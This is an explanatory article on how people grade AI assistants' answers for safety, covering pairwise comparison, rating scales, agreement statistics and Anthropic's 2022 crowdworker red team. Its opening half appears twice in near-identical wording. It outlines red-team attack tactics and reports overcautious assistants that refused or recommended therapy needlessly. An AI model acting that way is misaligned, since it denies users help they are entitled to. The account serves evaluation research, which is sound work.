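# Human grading of AI assistants' answers for safety, by pairwise comparison and red-team rating

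## How people grade an assistant's answers

Human grading of AI assistants means asking people to judge the answers that systems such as ChatGPT and Claude write, and using those judgements to measure the systems. These assistants run on large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from vast amounts of it. There is no answer key for a worried message about a rash or a quarrel with a landlord, so developers, outside researchers and the operators of public leaderboards use human raters, who may be paid crowdworkers, specialists such as doctors, or ordinary users. When grading for safety, raters look for answers that could hurt somebody, such as wrong medical advice or instructions for a crime.

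Raters grade answers in a few standard formats. In an absolute rating, the rater scores one answer on a fixed scale, such as from unsafe to safe. In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two answers to the same prompt (the user's message) and picks the better or safer one, or calls a tie. A difference-focused judgement is a comparison in which the interface or instructions direct the rater to the passages where the two answers differ. In red-team grading, the rater rates an assistant's answers to people who are deliberately trying to make it behave badly. Each format records only some information about an answer, and the information it leaves out can matter for safety.

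### One question in four formats

Suppose a person who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks an assistant whether ibuprofen is all right for a sore back. Taking both raises the risk of serious bleeding, so a safe answer includes that warning and advice to speak to a pharmacist or doctor before taking any ibuprofen. In answer A, the assistant approves ibuprofen for a few days, gives the usual dose and recommends taking it with food. In answer B, it approves the same dose and recommends seeing a doctor if the pain lasts more than a week. Neither answer mentions the bleeding risk.

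For an absolute rating, the rater needs a scale with a description for each point. *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026), a study of small language models, gives an example that runs from 0, "completely unsafe", through 3, which covers minor concerns, to 5, "completely safe". A score of 1 stands for significant concerns that could cause harm, and a rater who knows about warfarin might well give both answers a 1. Each score records a level of safety, so researchers can count the ratings at each level. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, had clinicians score answers from -2 to +2 and defined the failure rate as the share of ratings at -1 or below. But one rater may give a 1 where another gives a 2. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) point out in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* that scores can differ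 because raters read the steps differently as well as because they see different quality. A coarse scale also hides small differences, so if A and B both get a 1, the scores don't reflect the useful advice about seeing a doctor.

A pairwise comparison picks up that advice. The rater sees A and B side by side, without the models' names, and chooses B. Nobody has to decide what a 2 means. Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Which Prompts Make The Difference?*, also placed the answers left or right at random, in case some raters habitually favour one side. There is evidence that choosing is easier to do consistently than scoring. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) cites work by Carlson and Montgomery in which scores derived from pairwise choices were more reliable than experts' direct ratings of the same kind of text. But the comparison records only which answer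 the rater preferred, so the entry would also be "B wins" if B were excellent and A lethal.

Difference-focused judgement goes further in the same direction. The interface might highlight the advice about food in A and the advice about a doctor in B, and leave the identical dose in grey. This reduces the amount of reading, which is a problem with pairs. In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues interviewed people who had compared many similar texts. Three out of five called the work tedious or exhausting, and some had resorted to skimming. Highlighting makes a rater who skims two long answers less likely to miss the one sentence that makes one of them dangerous. However, it doesn't show when both answers lack the same warning.

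In red-team grading, the questions come from someone who wants the assistant to fail. The attacker might claim to be a pharmacist, complain that warnings waste time, and then press for the amounts of two drugs that would harm a relative without raising suspicion. A rater reads the exchange and scores how badly the assistant behaved. The score measures behavior under pressure that ordinary users rarely apply, so it is weak evidence of how often a patient with a sore back gets a bad answer. It also depends on the attacker, because an assistant that faced only lazy attacks will look safe.

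In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested how much the format changes the result, using general instructions rather than safety questions. They collected ratings from 1 to 7 for single answers and, independently, choices between the same answers in pairs. The order implied by the ratings disagreed with the choices in 58% of 500 human comparisons. That figure includes pairs with equal ratings but a clear choice, so it overstates how often the order was reversed. Raters also saw the answers in the inconsistent pairs as closer in quality. But some disagreements arose because annotators attended to different qualities in each format. In one case, they rated the denser answer higher but preferred the more accurate one when they saw the two together.

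Popp and colleagues found a milder effect. GPT-4 ranked first of four models and Mistral-7B last under all four methods: a five-point rating, a yes-or-no judgement, pairwise comparison, and a choice of the best and worst of four texts. The two middle models swapped places under pairwise comparison. Only five people used each method, so this is weak evidence at most, but it fits the idea that a change of format may reorder models with similar scores but not those far apart.

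### Shared failure

B won the comparison about warfarin, but a person who follows B's advice may bleed just as badly as one who follows A's. This is an example of a shared failure, a safety fault present in both answers of a pair. Raters cannot reveal such a fault by choosing between the answers, and adding more raters does not help. If ninety out of a hundred people choose B, that is strong evidence that B is better, but it does not show that the warning is missing from both answers.

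Some interfaces let the rater reject both answers. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of speech systems for Indian languages, offered "Both Good" and "Both Bad" as well as a choice between the two systems. A rater who noticed that both answers lacked a needed warning could record the fault by pressing "Both Bad". That information can be lost when the ratings are analysed. Boubdir and colleagues counted "both good" and "both bad" alike as ties, a common simplification when the aim is to rank models, so their data no longer distinguished two safe answers from two dangerous ones.

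How researchers count ties also affects the win rate, the share of comparisons that one assistant wins. Suppose raters compare two assistants on 100 prompts, and the first wins 45, loses 35 and ties 20. Its win rate is 45% if ties don't count as wins, 55% if each tie counts as half a win, and 56% if ties are left out. All three conventions are legitimate, so a win rate means little unless the reader knows which one the researchers used.

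An assistant can have a higher win rate than another in comparisons about safety and still give safe answers less often. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's technical report on its model of that name, gives both measures for the same prompts, chosen because they might elicit unsafe content. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an absolute safety score of 80.0%, the average share of safe answers over five categories of harm, while Command A scored 70.4%. Yet Claude won only 26.4% of its direct comparisons with Command A. The graders were language models, but the reason for the reversal would apply to human raters too. When both answers were equally safe, the rules gave the win to the one of higher quality, and by Cohere's account Claude tended to refuse in general terms where Command A engaged with the question. That rule is sensible for choosing a pleasant assistant, but it makes the win rate alone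 a misleading guide to which model is safer.

### From choices to scores

A leaderboard with dozens of models needs one number for each of them, and raters can't compare every model with every other on every prompt. The usual solution is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952 and which sports statisticians also use to rank teams. It gives each model a strength and assumes that the chance of a win depends only on the gap between two strengths:

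P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Here a and b are the strengths of A and B, and exp is the exponential function. Equal strengths give a probability of one half. The further a rises above b, the closer the probability comes to 1.

Suppose assistant A beats assistant B in three out of four comparisons, and B beats assistant C in two out of three. A's odds of beating B are 3 to 1, so the gap between their strengths is ln 3, or about 1.10. B's odds of beating C are 2 to 1, so the gap is ln 2, or about 0.69. If we set C's strength at 0, B's is 0.69 and A's is 1.79. The formula then predicts that A would beat C with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1.79)), or about 0.86, even though no rater has compared the two. Real votes don't fit this neatly, so a program searches for the strengths that make the observed votes most probable.

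*Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* estimated the uncertainty in the strengths by redrawing its votes at random 500 times and refitting the model each time. It ranked one system above another only when the two systems' ranges of estimated strength did not overlap. Many leaderboards also convert the strengths to the Elo scale used in chess, on which A's lead of 1.10 over B is about 191 points. Some also correct for the length and formatting of answers.

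Setting C at 0 in the example was arbitrary, because adding 5 to all three strengths would leave every gap, and so every predicted probability, the same. Bradley–Terry scores are therefore relative, and no point on the scale means "safe". If all three assistants always left out the bleeding warning, they could get the same scores as if they always included it. The model also gives each assistant a single strength, so it can't represent A being better on medicines and B on tax unless somebody fits the two subjects separately.

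Developers also use this formula in training. They often train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer people would prefer, and then use its scores to train the assistant. Bansal and colleagues describe the standard method, which discards ties and adjusts the reward model to score each preferred answer higher than the rejected one, with a penalty that depends only on the gap between the two scores. Cohere trained a Bradley–Terry reward model this way for Command A. A fault that both answers share does not affect which one people prefer, so these labels do not train the reward model to mark it down.

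People can also favor the system built on labels in the same format they use to judge it. Bansal and colleagues used an AI grader's labels to build one system on comparisons and another on ratings, then had people judge both. When people compared answers, the comparison-based system led the original model by 11.2 points of win rate and the rating-based system led by 5.3. When people rated single answers, the leads were 4 and 5 points, respectively.

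### Measuring agreement between raters

The simplest measure of inter-rater agreement is raw agreement, the share of answers to which two raters gave the same label. It overstates how well raters agree when one label is rare, as "unsafe" often is in safety work. For example, if two raters each mark 10 of 100 answers unsafe and overlap on 5, their raw agreement is 90%, even though they agree on only 5 of the 15 answers that at least one of them marked unsafe.

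| | Rater 2: unsafe | Rater 2: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: unsafe | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Rater 1: safe | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 5 + 85 answers, so raw agreement is 90%. But two people who each stamped "unsafe" on a random tenth of the answers would also agree most of the time. They would both stamp "unsafe" with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and both stamp "safe" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which makes 82% by chance alone. Cohen's kappa is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

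kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44

*Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (Moons and Vandervieren, 2025) describes kappa as the proportion of agreement that remains after chance agreement is removed. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

If the same two raters had each marked 50 answers unsafe and still disagreed on ten, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.80. Statisticians call this sensitivity the kappa paradox, and some regard a low kappa beside a high raw agreement as an artefact. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, note that kappa can be near 0 when raters agree on 85% of cases. I would be cautious about dismissing the low kappa in safety grading, because most of the 90% agreement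 comes from answers that neither rater marked unsafe. At least one rater marked 15 answers in the table unsafe, and both marked only 5 of them.

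## How people grade an assistant's answers

Human grading measures an AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, by asking people to judge its answers. These assistants run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text from vast amounts of existing text. There is no answer key for a worried message about a rash or a quarrel with a landlord, so developers, outside researchers and the operators of public leaderboards use human raters. The raters may be paid crowdworkers, specialists such as doctors, or ordinary users. When grading for safety, they look for answers that could hurt somebody, such as wrong medical advice or instructions for a crime.

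In an absolute rating, a rater scores one answer on a fixed scale, for example from unsafe to safe. In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two answers to the same prompt (the user's message) and picks the better or safer one, or calls a tie. A difference-focused judgement is a pairwise comparison in which the interface or instructions direct the rater to the passages that differ. In red-team grading, raters assess the assistant's answers to people who are deliberately trying to make it behave badly. Each format records only some of the information about an answer and can omit what matters for safety.

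### One question in four formats

Suppose a person who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks an assistant whether ibuprofen is all right for a sore back. Taking the two medicines together raises the risk of serious bleeding, so a safe answer includes that warning and advice to speak to a pharmacist or doctor before taking ibuprofen. The assistant gives two answers, neither of which mentions bleeding. In answer A, it approves ibuprofen for a few days, gives the usual dose and recommends taking it with food. In answer B, it approves the same dose and recommends seeing a doctor if the pain lasts more than a week.

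For an absolute rating, the rater needs a scale with a description for each point. *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026), a study of small language models, gives an example that runs from 0 ("completely unsafe") through 3 (minor concerns) to 5 ("completely safe"). A score of 1 means significant concerns that could cause harm, and a rater who knows about warfarin might well give both answers a 1. Because these ratings record how safe each answer is, researchers can count how many answers fall below a given level. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues had clinicians score answers from -2 to +2 and defined the failure rate as the share of ratings at -1 or below.

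Raters can interpret the steps of the scale differently, so one may give a 1 where another gives a 2. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) point out in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* that scores can differ for this reason as well as because raters see different quality. A coarse scale also hides small differences. A and B both get a 1, so the scores don't reflect the useful advice about seeing a doctor.

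A pairwise comparison captures that advice. The rater sees A and B side by side, without the names of the models, and chooses B without having to decide what a score of 2 means. In *Which Prompts Make The Difference?*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) also placed the answers left or right at random, in case some raters consistently favoured one side. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) cites work by Carlson and Montgomery in which scores derived from pairwise choices were more reliable than experts' direct ratings. But a pairwise comparison records only which answer the rater preferred, so the entry here, "B wins", is the same as it would be if B were excellent and A lethal.

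Difference-focused judgement goes further in the same direction. The interface might highlight the advice about food in A and the advice about a doctor in B, and leave the identical dose in grey. This reduces the amount of reading, which is a problem when comparing pairs. In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues interviewed five people who had compared many similar texts. Three called the work tedious or exhausting, and some had resorted to skimming. A rater who skims two long answers can miss the one sentence that makes one of them dangerous, and highlighting makes that less likely. However, it doesn't draw attention to a warning missing from both answers, because that isn't a difference between them.

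In red-team grading, the person asking the questions is trying to make the assistant fail. The attacker might claim to be a pharmacist, complain that warnings waste time, and then press for advice that would put a patient in danger. A rater reads the exchange and scores how badly the assistant behaved. The score measures behavior under pressure that ordinary users rarely apply, so it is a poor guide to how often those users get bad answers. It also depends on the attacker, because an assistant that faced only weak attacks will look safe.

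In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested whether rating answers singly gives the same result as choosing between them in pairs, using general instructions rather than safety questions. They collected ratings from 1 to 7 for single answers and, independently, choices between the same answers in pairs, then compared the order implied by the ratings with the choices. Across 500 human comparisons, the two disagreed 58% of the time. That figure includes pairs with equal scores but a clear choice, so not every disagreement was a reversal, and the raters also saw the answers in the inconsistent pairs as closer in quality. But some of the disagreement arose because annotators paid attention to different things in each format. In one instance, they rated the denser answer higher but preferred the more accurate one when they saw the two together.

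Popp and colleagues found a milder effect. GPT-4 ranked first of four models and Mistral-7B last under all four methods: a five-point rating, a yes-or-no judgement, pairwise comparison, and a choice of the best and worst of four texts. The two middle models swapped places under pairwise comparison. Only five people used each method, so this is a hint at most, but it fits the idea that large gaps between models remain when the format changes and small ones may not.

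### Shared failure

B won the comparison about warfarin, but both answers lack a warning, and a person who follows B's advice may bleed just as badly as one who follows A's. A safety fault present in both answers of a pair is a shared failure, and choosing between the answers cannot reveal it. Adding raters does not help. If ninety out of a hundred raters choose B, the result establishes with high confidence that B is better, but it still does not show that the warning is missing.

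Some interfaces let the rater reject both answers. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of speech systems for Indian languages, offered "Both Good" and "Both Bad" as options alongside the two systems. A rater who spotted the missing warning could record the fault by pressing "Both Bad". That information can be lost when the ratings are analysed. Boubdir and colleagues, who wanted to rank models, counted both "both good" and "both bad" as ties, which makes a pair of safe answers indistinguishable from a pair of dangerous ones in the resulting data.

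Ties also affect the win rate, the share of comparisons an assistant wins. Suppose raters compare two assistants on 100 prompts, and the first wins 45, loses 35 and ties 20. Its win rate is 45% if ties don't count as wins, 55% if each tie counts as half a win, and 56% if ties are excluded. All three conventions are legitimate, so a win rate means little unless readers know which one the researchers used.

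A model with a higher safety score than its rival can still win few direct comparisons, even when the comparison is about safety. Cohere's *Command A* (2025), a technical report on the company's model of that name, gives both measures for the same prompts, which the company chose for their potential to elicit unsafe content. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an absolute safety score, which averages the rates of safe answers across categories of harm, of 80.0%, while Command A scored 70.4%. Yet Claude won only 26.4% of its direct comparisons with Command A.

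The graders here were language models rather than people, but the reason for the reversal would apply to people too. When both answers were equally safe, the graders had to pick the higher-quality one, and Cohere says Claude tended to refuse in general terms where Command A engaged with the question. That rule is sensible for choosing a useful assistant, but anyone who saw only the win rate would have thought Command A was the safer model.

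### From choices to scores

A leaderboard with dozens of models needs one number for each of them, and raters can't compare every model with every other on every prompt. The usual solution is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952 and which also serves to rank sports teams. It gives each model a strength and assumes that the chance of a win depends only on the gap between two strengths:

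P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Here a and b are the strengths of A and B, and exp is the exponential function. The probability is one half when the strengths are equal and approaches 1 as a rises further above b.

Suppose assistant A beats assistant B in three comparisons out of four. The odds are 3 to 1, so the gap in strength is ln 3, or about 1.10. If B beats assistant C in two out of three, the odds are 2 to 1 and the gap is ln 2, or about 0.69. With C's strength set at 0, B's is 0.69 and A's is 1.79. The formula then gives A a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−1.79)), or about 0.86, of beating C, although no rater has compared them. Real votes don't fit this neatly, so a program searches for the strengths that make the observed votes most probable.

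*Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* estimated the uncertainty in the strengths by resampling its votes 500 times and refitting the model each time. It ranked one system above another only when the first system's whole range lay above the second's. Many leaderboards also convert the strengths to the Elo scale used in chess, where A's lead of 1.10 over B is about 191 points. Some correct for the length and formatting of answers.

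The choice of 0 for C was arbitrary. Adding 5 to all three strengths would leave every gap, and so every predicted probability, unchanged. Bradley–Terry scores are therefore relative, and no point on the scale means "safe". If all three assistants always left out the bleeding warning, their scores could be the same as if all three always included it. The model also gives each assistant only one strength, so it can't represent A being better on medicines and B on tax unless someone fits the two subjects separately.

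Developers use the same formula in training. They often train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer people would prefer, and use its scores to adjust the assistant. Bansal and colleagues describe the standard method, which discards ties and adjusts the reward model to score each preferred answer higher than the rejected one, with a penalty that depends only on the gap between the two scores. Cohere trained a Bradley–Terry reward model for Command A. When both answers share a fault, a label that records only which answer was preferred does not train the reward model to penalize it.

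A system can also rank higher when people judge it in the same format as the labels used to build it. Bansal and colleagues built one system from comparisons and another from ratings, using an automated grader for both sets of labels, and had people judge the results. When people compared answers, the comparison-based system led the original model by 11.2 points of win rate and the ratings-based system led it by 5.3. When people rated single answers, the leads were 4 and 5 points, respectively.

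### Measuring agreement between raters

The simplest measure of inter-rater agreement is raw agreement, the share of answers to which two raters gave the same label. It overstates how well raters agree when one label is rare, as "unsafe" often is in safety work. If two raters each mark 10 of 100 answers unsafe and overlap on 5, their raw agreement is 90%, even though they agree on only 5 of the 15 answers that at least one of them marked unsafe.

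| | Rater 2: unsafe | Rater 2: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: unsafe | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Rater 1: safe | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 5 + 85 answers, so raw agreement is 90%. But two people who each stamped "unsafe" on a random tenth of the answers would also agree most of the time. They would both stamp "unsafe" with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and both stamp "safe" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which makes 82% by chance alone. Cohen's kappa is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

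kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44

Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*, describe kappa as the proportion of agreement that remains after chance agreement is removed. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

If the same two raters had each marked 50 answers unsafe and still disagreed on ten, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.80. Geijer and colleagues call the combination of high raw agreement and low kappa contradictory, and mention an alternative statistic, Gwet's AC1, that stays closer to the raw figure. For safety grading, though, the low kappa is a useful warning, because most of the 90% agreement comes from answers that neither rater marked unsafe. At least one rater marked 15 answers in the table unsafe, and both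 marked only 5 of them. The automated graders in Cohere's safety comparisons matched human judgements only 77.7% of the time, but their kappa was 0.55, higher than that of the two raters who agreed 90% of the time.

Cohen's kappa works for two raters, and Fleiss's kappa extends it to larger groups by counting the pairs of raters who agree. If two of three raters mark an answer unsafe and the third marks it safe, one of the three pairs agrees, so that answer scores one third. The average score over all answers is the observed agreement, and the chance agreement is calculated from how often the whole group used each label. Fleiss's kappa requires the same number of raters for every answer. It also treats labels as unordered, so on a scale from 0 to 5, a disagreement between 0 and 5 counts the same as one between 4 and 5.

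Krippendorff's alpha handles both problems because it can be calculated with missing ratings and can weight each disagreement by its size. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. In the version for evenly spaced scales, the weight is the square of the distance between the ratings, so a disagreement between 0 and 5 counts 25 times as much as one between 4 and 5. For the two raters in the table, alpha is 0.45, slightly higher than kappa because of a correction for small samples. Social scientists commonly rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and draw only tentative conclusions from data with an alpha between 0.667 and 0.80.

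All these coefficients shift with the share of unsafe answers in the sample, so a kappa of 0.5 in one study and 0.6 in another does not show that the second group of raters was better. They can also be very imprecise. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, describe a hypothetical case in which five obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart traces as normal or abnormal. Kappa is 0.45, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.67. One obstetrician marks 12 traces abnormal, while the others mark between 6 and 9, and without that person kappa rises to 0.75. The calculation does not show whether that obstetrician was careless or was the only one to see the danger.

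### Reliability, validity and coverage

Reliability is the degree to which raters agree, and it is easiest to achieve when the task is narrow. For *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a test of whether models refuse unsafe requests, six annotators labelled the same 100 answers as refusal or compliance, and their average kappa was about 0.9. This makes the labelling a very good way to detect refusals. On the warfarin question, the same annotators would probably agree just as well that the assistant had complied, but their labels would not show that the warning was missing.

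Validity concerns whether the judgement measures safety at all, which agreement between raters can't establish. Checking it takes an outside criterion, such as a pharmacist's reference book for a question about warfarin, and many questions have none. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) compared raters' overall quality scores with ten types of error and found that refusals affected the scores most, while factual errors and inconsistencies affected them too little. The study also mixed in answers that the same model had written to a different prompt. Such answers should score lower on relevance but not on qualities unrelated to the prompt, such as fluency, and raters had trouble separating the two. Similarly, a rater who likes answer B may judge it safer than it is.

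Coverage is whether the sample contains the failures that matter. Elhassan and colleagues found that 89.9% of answers about electrocardiograms, the traces of the heart's electrical activity, failed on accuracy or harmlessness, compared with 0.5% of answers in endocrinology. The same assistants could appear to fail almost always or almost never, depending on which questions the clinicians were given. Rare failures are also easy to miss because a team can have only a limited number of answers graded. If an assistant gives a dangerous answer once in a thousand times, a random sample of 100 answers has about a nine-in-ten chance of containing none, and even flawless raters would then report a failure rate of zero.

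## Anthropic's crowdworker red team of 2022

Between November 2021 and June 2022, the AI company Anthropic paid 324 people in the United States to attack its language models and grade how well the attacks worked. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the project, which produced 38,961 attacks. Meta had already released about 5,000 similar conversations with smaller models, but Anthropic's project is a better starting point because the company published its instructions and data and measured how closely its raters agreed.

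### The task

Anthropic recruited 307 workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and 17 from the freelancing site Upwork. Each worker wrote a short description of the planned attack and then talked to an assistant, usually for one to four turns. At every turn the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, and the conversation continued from that reply. At the end, the worker rated how successful they had been at making the assistant say something bad, from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). Workers did not know which model they were attacking.

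The task combined pairwise comparison with absolute rating. Showing two replies gave the attacker twice as many chances to catch bad behavior. The choices also served as training data for a preference model (Anthropic's name for a reward model), which scored how harmless a reply was. But an attacker who saw two harmless replies still had to pick one as more harmful. The final rating only partly made up for this, because it covered a whole conversation and attackers were grading their own work.

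Anthropic left workers to decide for themselves what "harmful" meant, which may have affected what they found as well as how they graded it. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) rewrote five sets of real instructions, including Anthropic's, and gave the rewritten versions to an AI attacker. Attacks succeeded less often when the instructions defined the harm and more often when they included examples. Because the attacker was an AI, the experiment offers only indirect evidence about Anthropic's workers.

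Mechanical Turk workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations, and Upwork workers earned $20 an hour. Ganguli and colleagues estimate that they paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 in total, or about $1.50 per attack, and that engineering and computing raised the full cost at least tenfold. Paying by the task rewarded speed. Some workers reused a template that asked for an insulting term for one group after another, and about 50 people produced roughly 80% of the attacks.

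### Results by model type and size

The workers attacked four types of assistant, each in three sizes, measured by the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model). The plain model was a general language model with one example conversation to imitate. The prompted model had 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. In the rejection sampling type, the prompted model wrote 16 replies and the preference model selected the two least harmful. The fourth type used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the assistant to write replies that the preference model scores highly.

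| Parameters | Plain | Prompted | Rejection sampling | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 1,151 | 2,044 | 1,445 | 2,498 |
| 13 billion | 2,587 | 2,174 | 1,263 | 2,292 |
| 52 billion | 1,414 | 17,739 | 1,273 | 3,081 |

The table gives the number of attacks on each model. The largest prompted model received nearly half of them because Anthropic used those conversations to train the preference model.

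Workers reported success in about 35% of attacks. By their ratings, the rejection-sampling models were the hardest to attack, and the prompted models were no safer than the plain ones. The lack of improvement from prompting surprised Anthropic, because the same examples had reduced toxic language in its earlier tests on fixed prompts. The ratings showed no clear trend with model size.

The paper's main finding about size comes from a different measure, the lowest harmlessness score that the preference model gave to any reply in a conversation. On that measure, RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, and at 52 billion parameters they matched rejection sampling. The other three types changed little with size. I would give this result less weight than its prominence suggests, because the preference model is an automated grader and Anthropic had trained the RLHF models to score well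 on it. The human ratings did not show the same trend.

The results held when Ganguli and colleagues adjusted for each worker's skill, the harmfulness of the planned attack and the recruitment platform, so differences between workers do not seem to explain them. However, the rejection-sampling models tended to avoid harm by being evasive, so the low success of attacks against them does not mean that they handled difficult requests well.

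The red team found offensive language, help with violence and subtler failures such as advice on lying and cheating. It also left gaps. Nobody tried to obtain malicious programs, although the models had been trained on some Python code. Anthropic's own staff found that the RLHF model would produce offensive text if asked to play a malevolent character, but the published data contains no attacks of that type. Some workers asked for instructions for making bombs or drugs, and Anthropic did not know whether they could tell a dangerous answer from a useless one. Ganguli and colleagues suggested bringing in specialist organisations, and later projects used expert red teams.

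### The review study

Anthropic then tested how much the success ratings depended on who gave them. It randomly sampled 500 attacks on the 52-billion-parameter prompted model and 500 on the RLHF model of the same size. Three reviewers from Upwork read each conversation and rated the attacker's success on the same scale from 0 to 4. Agreement among the three reviewers and the attacker, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.32.

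Part of the disagreement came from the scale, because Fleiss's kappa treats ratings of 3 and 4 as a full disagreement. When Anthropic counted 3 and 4 as success and all other ratings as failure, kappa rose to 0.49. Leaving out the attackers' ratings raised it to 0.55. Attackers may have judged differently because they knew what they had been trying to get, but Anthropic did not test this. Ganguli and colleagues describe the agreement as poor to fair.

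A rough calculation shows what a kappa of 0.49 means for a single conversation. Suppose raters call 35% of attacks successful, the rate that the attackers reported across the whole project. If one rater calls a particular attack successful, the chance that another agrees is

0.35 + 0.49 × (1 − 0.35) = 0.67

So a second rater would disagree with about one in three of these verdicts. One rater's verdict is too unreliable to decide whether a particular reply was dangerous, and an important case needs several raters or an expert.

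Averages are more dependable because one rater's harshness can offset another's leniency. The largest rejection-sampling model received 1,273 attacks. If these were independent, a success rate of 35% would have a 95% margin of error of about plus or minus 2.6 percentage points. The real margin is wider because so many attacks came from the same 50 people. Anthropic also assigned models to workers at random, which made it less likely that the harshest raters would all grade the same model.

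Averaging cannot remove an error that the raters share, such as failing to recognise a dangerous recipe. The raters' backgrounds could also affect their ratings, but Anthropic could not check this because it collected its demographic survey anonymously and could not link the answers to the ratings. Later work, such as the STAR study, examined that question.

Reviewing the attacks meant reading unpleasant material, so Anthropic let reviewers preview a conversation and skip it. In 49 survey responses from a pool of 15 people, the average rating for feeling upset was 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 4. Reviewers answered the survey irregularly, so the responses may not represent the people who found the work hardest.

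### Why helpfulness and harmlessness pulled apart

Anthropic was using the same kind of comparison to train its assistant. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes two separate sets of comparisons. For one, workers asked for help with ordinary tasks and chose the more helpful reply. For the other, they attacked the model and chose the more harmful reply. The first round of data contained about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-team comparisons. Anthropic left out pairs where the worker expressed only the weakest preference.

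Preference models learned nearly opposite preferences from the two collections. A model trained on only one did significantly worse at predicting workers' choices in the other than the 50% expected from random guessing. For example, a model that has learned to reward helpfulness will favour the reply with the better plan when a user asks for help with a robbery, while one that has learned only to avoid harm will favour refusal even when the request is innocent.

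Some of Anthropic's early assistants were too cautious and recommended therapy whenever a user expressed the slightest displeasure. Bai and colleagues attribute this to refusal being easier to learn than helpfulness. An assistant can earn a very good harmlessness score by saying it can't answer, as long as it recognises a harmful request.

Workers picked the more harmful reply at each turn, and the attack continued from it. This made the problem worse, because later turns contained few examples of an assistant handling a dangerous request well. A good reply might explain why the request is harmful and try to talk the person out of it, which Bai and colleagues call acting as a "hostage negotiator". If one reply gives dangerous help and the other is a curt refusal, the comparison teaches the model to prefer the refusal but contains no example of a better reply.

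In early versions of the task, some workers were confused by having to provoke harmful replies but choose the less harmful one, and they made mistakes. Anthropic partly solved the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in training. Larger preference models also performed better when trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data.

Researchers and crowdworkers agreed on which reply was better in about 63% of roughly 320 comparisons, a kappa of about 0.26 if chance agreement was 50%. Bai and colleagues suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because their preference model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set. The largest preference model's choices matched the researchers' slightly more often than the crowdworkers' did, although it was trained on crowdworkers' choices. This was probably because training on tens of thousands of choices averaged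 out some of the individual errors.

Anthropic selected its workers for the quality of their writing rather than for agreement, on the theory that people who held interesting conversations would also judge well. It tried having workers review one another's conversations, but those who discussed difficult topics often got lower agreement scores, so removing workers with low scores could have removed some of the most useful conversations. The workers missed some plain falsehoods and often preferred replies with web links that did not work.

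By December 2022, Anthropic was trying to do without human labels for harmlessness. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes a method that starts with an assistant trained on human judgements of helpfulness alone and uses feedback from an AI model to make it harmless.

### Agreement in a later red-teaming study

Raters agreed much more closely in a study by Appen, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI. Van Doren and Ford (2025), in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, had 26 experienced red teamers write 726 prompts, half with text alone and half with text and an image. Four models each answered every prompt once. Seventeen other trained annotators rated the 2,904 responses from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful), without knowing which model had written them. They gave 47,408 ratings.

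| Model | Attack success rate | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19% | 0.818 |
| Qwen VL Plus | 39% | 0.794 |
| Pixtral 12B | 62% | 0.689 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% | 0.534 |
| All four | 33% | 0.799 |

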